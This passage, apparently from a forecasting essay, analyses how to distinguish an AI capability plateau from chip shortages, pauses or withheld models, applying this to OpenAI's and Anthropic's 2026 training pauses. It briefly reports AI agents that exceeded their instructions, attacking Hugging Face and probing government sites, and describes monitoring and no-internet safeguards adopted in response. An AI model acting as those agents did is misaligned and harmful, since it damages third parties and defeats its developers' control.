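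METR's later revision of its task set shows that the measurements from that summer were weak evidence of whether progress had slowed. On the original tasks, the time horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3, released in April, to 138 minutes for GPT-5, released 113 days later. That implies a doubling time of about 204 days, close to the long-run average, which suggests that progress had returned to its normal pace. On the revised tasks, the two models score 121 and 214 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 137 days and suggests that progress was still fast. The two models' error bars overlap on both task sets.

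In late November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the original tasks, more than double GPT-5's score from three and a half months earlier. At Greenblatt's rate of one doubling every 170 days, time horizons would have reached two work weeks around the start of 2028, but at the present pace they will get there around the end of 2026.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data available up to some moment and checked how well each predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. This is a fairer test than asking which curve best fits the past, since a flexible curve can fit almost any past data.

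Three of the four measures (the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration, but WeirdML did not. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, best described the trend in those three measures. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The acceleration may not extend much beyond programming and mathematics, which dominate all three measures and have answers that machines can check.

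So the "wall" reports were broadly right about pretraining at the time. Bigger pretrained models were bringing smaller gains than the companies had come to expect. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, which suggests that OpenAI saw better returns elsewhere. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* has so far been wrong about a general plateau, but it also places the start of the slowdown in base-model growth just after o1-preview's release. Even so, "wall" was too strong a word, because models without reasoning kept improving and OpenAI later returned to scaling up with GPT-6 Astra, its largest training run to date.

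The reports were wrong as a guide to overall progress because a second method was already taking over from the first. Anyone relying on them also needed to know what else the companies were trying. Two months before the reports, OpenAI had begun selling a product that used the second method. Greenblatt warned in 2025 that reinforcement learning might also bring diminishing returns if the underlying pretrained model stayed the same. In the thirteen months between GPT-5 and Astra, METR's estimate of the leading time horizon grew about elevenfold.

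## Telling a plateau from restraint and from shortage

The "wall" reports of 2024 showed that knowing progress has slowed isn't enough to predict how long the slowdown will last. That depends on the cause, so the cause makes a large difference to an AGI forecast. A plateau lasts until researchers find a new method, which could take two years or twenty. An input shortage lasts until somebody makes more chips, builds more power stations or raises more money, which takes a fairly predictable time. A pause can end as soon as the companies change their minds. If a company is withholding a finished model, some of the progress that seems missing has already happened.

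### What to expect under each explanation

Suppose a leading company's public models stop improving at their usual rate. The table lists evidence outsiders might examine and what they should expect to see under each possible cause.

| What to look at | Plateau | Input shortage | Pause or pacing | Withheld release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals outside the pause | Catch up, then slow down at about the same level | Slow down too, if they need the same supplies | Catch up, then overtake | Overtake the leader's public models |
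| Open-weight and Chinese models | Close the gap, then stall | Depends on their own supplies | Keep improving, unless they copy the leader | Keep improving, unless they copy the leader |
| Gap between internal and public models | Small | May grow, if the best model costs too much to offer widely | Shrinks if training has stopped | Large and growing |
| Results per unit of computing power | Fall | Hold up | Hold up in small experiments | Hold up |
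| Cost of a fixed level of capability | Can keep falling for years | Falls more slowly, or rises | Keeps falling | Keeps falling |
| Chip orders and data-centre building | Companies cut back, after a delay | Orders stay high, deliveries run late, prices rise | Mostly continue | Continue |
| Staff moves | Towards other methods | Towards companies with more chips | Towards companies still training, or into safety work | Little change |
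| Return of the old trend | Only with a new method | Gradual, as supplies grow | Fast once training resumes | Immediate, on release |

Rivals' progress can help distinguish a pause from a plateau, because a pause affects only the companies that take part, whereas a plateau affects everybody who uses the same methods. But a company behind the leader can improve for a while by catching up, even if the methods are nearly exhausted. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, were four months behind the best closed ones. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the leader stopped tomorrow, open-weight models should therefore keep improving until about April whatever the reason for the stop. Only after that could we tell a pause from a plateau, by whether some rival clearly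 beat the leader's last model.

Chinese developers are the obvious rivals to watch, because an agreement among American companies would not cover them. But they are short of chips. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By its count, six leading Chinese companies together earn roughly a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If Chinese models caught up with American ones and then stalled, a shortage of chips or money would explain the stall about as well as a plateau would. A plateau would be very hard to believe in if Chinese models went well past American ones despite their developers having far less computing power and revenue.

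The best way to tell a plateau from a shortage is to measure results per unit of computing power. Developers train a series of small models, each with more computing power than the last, and fit a curve, known as a scaling law, to the results. The curve predicts how well a much larger model should perform. If large models keep falling short of the prediction, the method is reaching a plateau. If they match it but the company can't get enough chips for the next model, the problem is a shortage. A company that has paused its biggest training runs can usually continue the small ones, so it could show outside evaluators that the curve still holds.

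*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that such curves have predicted the results of larger models in the same family remarkably well but have failed in other settings. The curves also predict only what the developer chose to measure. This is often the model's error in predicting text, and a lower error doesn't guarantee a more useful model.

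A large gap between internal and public models is the best sign of a withheld release. *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), summarises an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' most capable models are safe to release. The report is based on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. This is fairly good evidence that stronger unreleased models exist, but it doesn't show how much better they are than the public ones. Part of the difference may come from a larger token budget. Parekh calculates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, around ten times what a $200-a-month subscription would allow in that time. An evaluator who wants to compare the models themselves has to give both the same budget.

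A company may also keep a model internal because it lacks the chips to offer it to millions of people. Epoch AI expects that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. From outside, this could look much like withholding a model for safety, but the company would release the model once it had enough chips. Evaluators who confirm that a stronger model exists should therefore also ask what it costs to run. In a training pause, by contrast, the company trains no new models, so each release narrows the gap between its public and internal models.

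The speed of the return to the old trend is probably the most reliable evidence, but it is the last to become available. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. If a pause removed six months of progress, public models would be about seven points below the trend. Chip deliveries and small-scale research would have continued during the pause, so the first large training runs after it should recover most of those points. A company at a plateau would gain much less from resuming training than its old scaling curve predicted.

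Chip orders are weaker evidence than they seem. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A company that had given up on bigger models could keep buying chips to serve its customers, and a company in a genuine pause might cancel an order to save money. Still, chip orders are a capital investment, which Sarma and colleagues count among the inputs with a predictive signal because investors lose money when they are wrong. Staff moves are noisier evidence, because people also change jobs for better pay. A researcher who has lost faith in the current methods might leave to try others, and one frustrated by a pause might join a company that is still training models.

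### Limits and temporary frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could stall progress from AGI to superintelligence, most of which apply just as well to progress towards AGI. Two are input shortages. Developers may run out of good training data, and their need for money, chips and energy may grow faster than supply. A third is restraint, whether companies choose it or governments impose it. The other four could produce a plateau. The present kind of neural network may not be enough, research may get harder as people use up the easy ideas, models trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones, and developers may have no good way to grade systems more capable than the graders.

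A shortage of training data can turn into a different kind of limit. Companies train on text faster than people write it. If they naively train models on other models' output, performance levels off and can even get worse. But a model can spend extra computing time improving its answers, and developers can then train the next model on the improved versions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became superhuman at chess and Go by repeating a similar loop. If the loop works for general models, developers can make up for the shortage of data with more chips. Otherwise, they will have reached a plateau with methods that need ever more text.

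Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. They cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training more people takes years, but a company can copy an AI researcher. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power (raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. This argument covers only the thinking part of research. Experiments need their own chips, and some take a fixed time no matter how many researchers there are.

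The grading problem could also confuse outsiders. A lack of hard enough tests would both weaken reinforcement learning and leave the benchmarks saturated, so progress could really plateau just as the benchmarks stopped being able to measure it.

Genewein and colleagues do not claim to know which of these problems are fundamental limits and which will only slow progress. A problem that takes researchers a year to overcome looks just like a plateau during that year. Any verdict of "plateau" that early should be tentative, even if rivals have stalled and the scaling curves have bent.

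### Chips, memory, power and money in late 2026

Outsiders can check for an input shortage more easily than for the other causes, because many companies sell chips, memory and power, and some publish their sales. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant, and they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

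Sales of computing power can grow more slowly than before and still grow fast. If they rise 2.5-fold a year, the industry sells more computing power each year than in all earlier years combined. Raw computing power also understates what newer chips can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

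Even so, Epoch AI found in June that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chip sales. Developers have managed this partly by training for longer and using more chips at once, but they can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips forever. From its analysis of who uses AI computing power, Epoch AI concludes that the whole build-out would have to speed up for scaling to continue. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year.

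Money could also become a constraint. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page includes a June projection that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies together would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at this rate. The leading developers show no sign of cutting back. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, and Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's computing spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

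Memory has been in short supply as well. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. A March entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies this memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, as the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025, rather than the processors themselves. Memory prices are therefore a useful public indicator. They should fall if AI companies conclude that bigger models are no longer worth building and cancel their orders.

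Electricity supply is also tight. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's view that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with the growth of AI data centres.

So the inputs are scarce but still growing quickly. If public models stalled in the next few months, a shortage would be a plausible part of the explanation. As of early December, they have not stalled. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on the Epoch index, five points above the previous record and above the trend for earlier reasoning models.

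### The falling price of a given score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures how the cost of a fixed level of performance has changed on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the lowest cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, which cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. This 750-fold fall is far steeper than the average.

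This trend is good evidence that engineers are still finding efficiencies, but weak evidence against a plateau in the abilities of the best models. Genewein and colleagues point out that today's abilities could become cheap and widespread even if the best models stopped improving. They also attribute part of the fall in prices to competition, and estimate that the underlying computing cost is falling more slowly, at fourfold a year.

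The most advanced results can get more expensive at the same time. Epoch AI explains that harder tasks often take more steps, so a model has to write and compute more on every attempt. A plateau might first appear as a record score that was barely higher than the previous record but cost ten times as much. Someone who looked only at the price of last year's performance would miss it.

The price of reaching a fixed score is more useful for detecting a shortage. If chips became scarce enough, providers would charge more or ration access, and the price would fall more slowly or start to rise. Better algorithms could hide the shortage for a while, because they let a provider serve the same customers with fewer chips.

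### A worked comparison

Suppose a leading company has announced a pause and its public models have stopped improving. An observer thinks restraint (a pause or a withheld release) and a plateau are equally likely explanations, and ignores shortage for now. All probabilities in this example are illustrative. The observer then learns three things.

| What the observer learns | Probability under restraint | Probability under a plateau | Likelihood ratio |
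|---|---|---|---|
| Unbound rivals pass the leader's last model and keep advancing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Outside evaluators confirm a stronger unreleased model | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 |
| The company trims its chip orders | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the three pieces of evidence are independent, the observer can multiply the ratios:

3.5 × 6 × 0.4 = 8.4

Together, the evidence moves the odds from even to 8.4 to 1 in favour of restraint, a probability of 8.4 / 9.4, or about 89%. The cut in chip orders alone would have lowered the probability from 50% to 29%, but the other evidence outweighs it.

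The evaluators' evidence affects the result most. If the company had refused to admit any evaluators, and the observer treated the refusal as uninformative, the remaining evidence would give odds of 1.4 to 1, or 58%. If evaluators had looked properly and found no stronger model, the ratio for the evaluators' row would be 0.4 / 0.9, and the result would be 38%. This finding would count less against a company that said it had stopped training early, because that company might have nothing new to show.

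With plausible numbers, adding a shortage as a third explanation changes the result only a little. Suppose each explanation starts with a one-in-three chance, and the three observations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 under a shortage. The probability of restraint is then 82%, of a plateau 10% and of a shortage 8%.

### Why 89% is too confident

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, and here they probably aren't. Suppose progress has plateaued, but companies can still buy slightly higher scores by spending far more on each task. Rivals would slightly outscore the leader by spending more, and evaluators would find an expensive internal model that beat the public one. Both observations would result from higher spending, so multiplying their ratios would count the same evidence twice.

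To correct for this, the observer needs to estimate how likely evaluators are to find a stronger model if there is a plateau and rivals have already moved ahead. That probability might be 0.3 instead of 0.1. If the probability under restraint stays at 0.6, the evaluators' ratio falls from 6 to 2. The combined odds then fall to 2.8 to 1, which lowers the probability of restraint from 89% to 74%.

The sources of evidence can also be linked. Three newspapers that rely on one company briefing provide only one piece of evidence, and evaluators may see only the models and documents that the company selects. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect signals instead of looking for a definitive one. This is sensible, but it helps only to the extent that the signals can be wrong independently of each other. They also warn that outsiders who try to infer from indirect signs how far a laboratory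 has automated its research will be far less reliable than the laboratory's own monitoring. Much the same is probably true of inferring why a company has slowed down.

Small probabilities are especially suspect. Raising the 0.1 in the table to 0.2 would by itself lower the answer from 89% to 81%, and nobody has seen enough AI plateaus to rule out 0.2. An observer who considered all this might reasonably say "about three in four."

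### Causes that operate together

The AI winters combined technical failure with a loss of funding, and the same could happen again. If the largest builders of data centres depend on outside money, a widely believed rumour of a plateau, even a false one, could raise their borrowing costs and create a real shortage. In such cases it makes more sense to ask how much of the slowdown each cause explains than to pick a single cause.

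A rough calculation can help. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on computing hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together these make effective computing power grow about 11-fold a year, which they round down to ten. If spending stopped growing, the other two would still give 4.5-fold growth. Assume also that the capabilities index rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective computing power. The index, which has been rising by 14 points a year, would then rise by

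14 × ln 4.5 / ln 11.25 ≈ 8.7 points a year

If the index actually rose by 7 points, the spending freeze would account for about 5.3 of the 7 missing points. The other 1.7 would need a different explanation, but the growth rates are too uncertain for such a small difference to mean much. If the index rose by only 3 points, nearly 6 would be unexplained, and a plateau or restraint would have to account for some of the shortfall.

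### Rivals that copy the leader

Copying can make a pause look like a plateau. A follower can train its model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or pick up the leader's ideas from papers and former employees. When the leader stops, the follower catches up over some months and then has nothing left to copy. All the developers end up at about the same level, as they would at a plateau.

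With the numbers in the worked comparison, a stall by rivals would lower the probability of restraint from 50% to 27%. If the rivals mostly copy the leader, and so would overtake it with a probability of only 0.3 under restraint and 0.1 under a plateau, the same stall would lower the probability of restraint only to 44%. An observer can judge which case applies by checking whether the rivals have ever set records of their own, and whether their big improvements have usually come a few months after the leader's.

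An agreement to slow down that every major developer joins causes a similar difficulty, because it leaves no independent rivals to watch. The more completely the agreement succeeds, the more forecasters have to depend on evaluators inside the companies. A memory shortage can also slow most developers at the same time.

### A plateau that makes restraint cheap

The announcement of a pause is poor evidence that a company's methods still work, because a company that expects little from its next training run gives up almost nothing by cancelling it, saves the money and gains a reputation for responsibility. Cancelling is a large sacrifice for a company that expects the run to produce a far better model. Executives who are about to sell shares also have an obvious reason to say "pause" rather than "plateau".

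The executives may be sincere. People can believe that a technology is dangerous and find it easier to act on that belief once they have less to lose by acting. The pause and the plateau would then both be real. A forecaster needs to know what would happen if the company started training again, and debating the executives' motives wouldn't answer that.

Some actions are better evidence of a deliberate pause than an announcement is, because they would make little sense at a plateau. A company might hold back a finished model that customers would pay for, keep paying for idle chips to resume quickly, or let evaluators see that its scaling curve hasn't bent. A company at a plateau wouldn't have a much stronger model to hold back and would have little use for idle chips. If a company does none of these things, its pause may still be sincere, but outsiders will have little evidence until it resumes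 large training runs and they can see how quickly it returns to the old trend.

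## Applying the test to the training pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice between July and October 2026, and Anthropic has postponed the first stage of its next model until January. OpenAI acted after incidents in which its AI agents went beyond their instructions, in the worst case attacking another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic says no incident prompted its delay.

The two companies stopped different stages of development, so customers could notice OpenAI's halts within weeks but may not notice Anthropic's delay for months.

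### OpenAI's slowdown in July and August

*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the first halt to July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In early August, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and delayed the model's wider release, according to *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026).

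On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which attributed the slowdown to the attack and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the critical level for cybersecurity. *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI had stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while other training continued.

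OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" because its standards for monitoring, security and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) had to stay ahead of the risks, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). That statement gives a reason for the slowdown but no test outsiders could use to tell when it should end.

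OpenAI kept giving up some computing capacity after the two weeks ended. Deutscher describes a new monitoring system that needs about 20% as much hardware as the work it watches. With a fixed number of chips, the monitored work gets 1 / 1.2, or about 83%, of the capacity it had before. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a measure that used less hardware. But OpenAI needs protection from its own agents whether or not its training methods still work, so the monitoring is better evidence that the company is sincere than that it could be progressing faster.

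The slowdown did not hold Astra back for long, since the first customers received it on 3 September.

### Calls for the whole industry to slow down

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the field would have to agree on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that developers might have to slow down because AI was automating more research while monitoring was becoming less reliable (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, 2026).

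Three days after that report, Amodei published his first essay on pacing. He gave the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to slow down. He thought every frontier developer should act as though the attack had been its own. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved the same way could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Altman publicly supported Amodei's call. But the two chief executives' public agreement was not a binding limit, and each company still had to decide for itself. Amodei warned that some useful kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. In late September President Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but Condon reports that Trump also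 told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### OpenAI's halt in September

On 25 September OpenAI announced a broader halt. It had stopped training and evaluating its latest models and stopped using them internally for work that involves operating tools. 北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which that month's incident had occurred and planned to start a new one with more work on alignment.

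OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. Before resuming, it barred internet access during frontier training, set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and fixed what they found. Training restarted on 1 October, according to OpenAI's statement of 23 October, which Reuters covered in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

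The halt lasted 6 days counting from the announcement, or 11 if OpenAI stopped on the day of the incident, which 北京商报 gives as 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September, which would allow for a halt of about four weeks, but that date is probably a misprint for the 20th.

This halt was short, but it may have slowed OpenAI's research considerably while it lasted. The company's researchers hand much of their work to agents, which need tools to do most of it. Stopping the best models from using tools therefore delayed training and also left researchers with less help.

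### Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work more quietly. 北京商报 reports that after incidents of its own came to light in the summer, the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, froze the configuration of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training.

The larger step came on 30 November. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better alignment and better security around the model's weights, which a thief could copy and run. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

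*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect current products. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to safety work. Research on better models continues with fewer people.

Amodei is pausing one stage of his own company's work, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development across the field "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely.

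Anthropic will also try a waiting period. When it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. If it finished such a model on 1 March, researchers working on capabilities would have to use older models until the 15th. This is a form of pacing that acts directly on the self-improvement loop. Amodei wants legislation to set a longer wait for every frontier developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

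### What six weeks is worth

If progress stopped completely for *d* days while the trend continued with a doubling time of *D* days, the developer would fall below trend by

1 − 2^(−d/D)

Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025. At that rate, six weeks is 0.31 of a doubling (42 / 135), which leaves the developer about 19% below trend. At the latest doubling time, about 110 days, six weeks is 0.38 of a doubling and the shortfall is 23%.

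| Doubling time | Doublings lost in six weeks | Shortfall after six weeks | Shortfall after 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days (long-run average, as of 2025) | 0.20 | 13% | 4% |
| 135 days (2025) | 0.31 | 19% | 5% |
| 110 days (latest trend) | 0.38 | 23% | 7% |
| 89 days (METR's fastest estimate, January 2026) | 0.47 | 28% | 8% |

If the latest trend put the developer's time horizon at 100 hours, the delay would leave it at about 77. METR's estimates for the strongest models could be wrong by a factor of two, so one measurement would not be enough to detect the difference. A complete stop would have to last one doubling time, nearly 16 weeks, before the shortfall was as large as that error. Averaging the results of four models with independent errors would cut this to about eight weeks, which is still longer than Anthropic's delay so far.

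Other measures are not much better. The leading score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, or about 1.6 points every six weeks, while Anthropic's latest release beat the previous record by five points. METR's latest figure is for Astra, which OpenAI released before its September halt and before Anthropic's delay, so the figure can't reflect either.

All of this overstates the likely effect of Anthropic's delay, because only one stage of development has stopped. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project's model that postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even a three-day delay would leave capability only about 2% below trend.

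The estimate is plausible because researchers can keep finding better algorithms before January, and the postponed run can include them. Anthropic can also use the spare computing power for experiments or for further training of models it already has. The next model may come out six weeks late, but it should be somewhat better than it would have been in November. Customers would notice the late release more than any change in the overall rate of progress.

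Lifland expects the 14-day wait to matter more if Anthropic keeps it while AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, it delays the use of the models that do the research, so the delay grows with each generation. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland's model gives a delay of about two months for the first milestone and 3.5 to 5 months for the second. These are medians of very wide ranges.

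Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and he is right commercially, though a delay can be a real commercial sacrifice without slowing the field much. He notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay could erase almost half of that lead. It would erase between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

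OpenAI already expects more pauses, and their effects would add up. If every leading developer stopped completely for six weeks each year and otherwise kept to the 110-day trend, the doubling time measured over several years would be about 124 days (110 × 365 / 323). That 14-day increase is smaller than the change METR saw when it revised its tasks in January 2026, so a forecaster could easily miss a series of pauses or mistake it for an early sign of a plateau.

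### What else the companies might gain

The simplest explanation for the pauses is that the companies are worried, and their behaviour fits this reasonably well. OpenAI threw away a training run and pays continuously for monitoring, while Anthropic moved people away from the work that keeps it ahead. Amodei was already concerned about AI risk before Anthropic was founded, and was working on it in 2016.

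A developer this worried could still have reason not to stop on its own, as a commenter called RogerDearnaley argues under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose the developer thinks a good outcome is 80% likely if it builds the most powerful AI itself, but only 60% likely if a rival does. Stopping alone would give the rival the lead and make a good outcome less likely. The developer would therefore ask everyone to slow down while slowing only a little itself, which is roughly what Anthropic has done. The weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can believe it is the careful one.

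Some of Anthropic's critics think it is doing too little. Lifland believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence. He thinks the company sometimes acts against its own interests to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. These serious criticisms of Anthropic's judgment would make little sense if its methods had stopped working, because there would be no need to negotiate years of delay for a technology that had already stalled.

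Anthropic may also have had a financial motive. Lotz notes that the second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading. Postponing a training run moves some spending into the next year, and a newly listed company has reason to want good early results. But Amodei announced the delay after the sale, so the announcement couldn't have raised the price investors paid. The savings might also be small if Anthropic had already committed to paying for the chips.

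A pause also has commercial value because it gives customers time to catch up. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and customers are still learning to use the models it already sells. When chips are scarce, the company can use those not needed for pretraining to serve paying customers. A six-week gap would then bring in revenue and allow more time for safety work. This explanation doesn't require the methods to be failing or the safety concerns to be false.

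The charge of protecting incumbents dates back at least to the July statement, which critics quickly called regulatory capture and virtue signalling. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. The AI Daily Brief said all these criticisms had merit. The investor David Sacks, who became President Trump's AI adviser in 2025, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

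The best argument for this view is that audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and a speed limit for everyone would tend to preserve the existing order, with Anthropic near the top. A leader whose methods had stalled might want such protection most, because its rivals would be about to catch up. But Anthropic's delay gives rivals six extra weeks. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei's view that American states should be free to pass stricter laws and that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability. An incumbent seeking rules that suit it would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

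Several of these motives could apply at once. Most of them are weak evidence about whether progress will continue, because a company acting out of greed or fear could still have methods that work.

### Whether the pauses hide exhausted methods

The most important suspicion for an AGI forecast is that the companies are calling a plateau a pause. This suspicion is strongest when limited to pretraining, the stage that Anthropic has delayed and whose returns disappointed developers in 2024. If Anthropic expected little from the next run, it could look responsible by postponing it while giving up little.

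A commenter called Archimedes offers a milder version under StanislavKrym's post. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one group of models and be about to use its computing power for their later training, as it would have done anyway. The "pause" would then be a favourable description of an ordinary gap between pretraining runs, which could occur even if Anthropic's methods weren't exhausted. Another commenter replies that an insider would probably expose a fake pause, but employees might not feel strongly enough to report a mislabelled gap, which is a much smaller offence than a secret training run.

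Several pieces of evidence count against a general plateau. Amodei says progress has sped up since the summer. He has an interest in saying so, but METR also found faster progress at Anthropic in its November assessment. Claude Fable 5.2 set its above-trend record on the Epoch index only three weeks before Amodei announced the delay. The employees' fears about unreleased models, which Axios reported in late November, are also evidence, because people don't usually fear the release of a disappointing model.

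OpenAI's pauses are even harder to explain as cover for a plateau. The first came while the company was preparing its most capable model, which it released within weeks, and the second lasted at most 11 days. Neither was long enough to hide a lack of progress. By December OpenAI also had GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to that model.

A rough calculation for Anthropic shows how much the answer depends on which version of the suspicion is tested. Suppose an observer starts with even odds on restraint and exhausted methods as explanations for the pause, then weighs two pieces of evidence using illustrative probabilities.

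| Evidence | If Anthropic is holding back | If all its methods are exhausted | If only pretraining is exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record above the trend three weeks earlier | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| More than 100 technical staff moved to safety work | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The likelihood ratios favouring restraint over a general plateau are 3.5 and 2. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 7 to 1 in favour of restraint, a probability of about 88%. If the alternative is a plateau in pretraining alone, the first ratio falls to about 1.2, because reinforcement learning could have produced the record. The odds are then 2.3 to 1, or 70%.

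The public evidence makes a general plateau unlikely, but it is much weaker on whether larger pretraining runs still produce worthwhile gains. Astra's success is slight evidence that they do, since OpenAI built the model on its largest pretraining run to date. But Astra also had extensive later training, so we can't tell from its success how much the larger run contributed.

Even the narrower possibility matters less than it might seem, because overall progress sped up after pretraining results disappointed companies in 2024. A second disappointment would weaken a forecast of imminent AGI mainly if reinforcement learning needed better pretrained models to keep improving, as Greenblatt thought it might.

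January should provide more evidence. If Anthropic begins the postponed run at its original size, it must still expect a worthwhile return. If it keeps delaying the run or makes it much smaller, the suspicion of a plateau deserves more weight, unless somebody outside the company can confirm that unfinished safety work is the reason.

### What embedded evaluators can check

For that kind of confirmation, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company much as employees do. In his September essay, he compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's own staff. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment both during training and in finished models.

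Ordinary testing of a finished model can't do this. A tester who receives a model in March can measure its abilities, but can't tell whether the company left its chips idle in December or spent December training something else. To check a claimed pause, evaluators would need a few particular records:

- the training schedule from before the decision, which would show whether the pause was just an ordinary gap between runs
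- logs of large computing jobs, which would show what stopped and when it resumed
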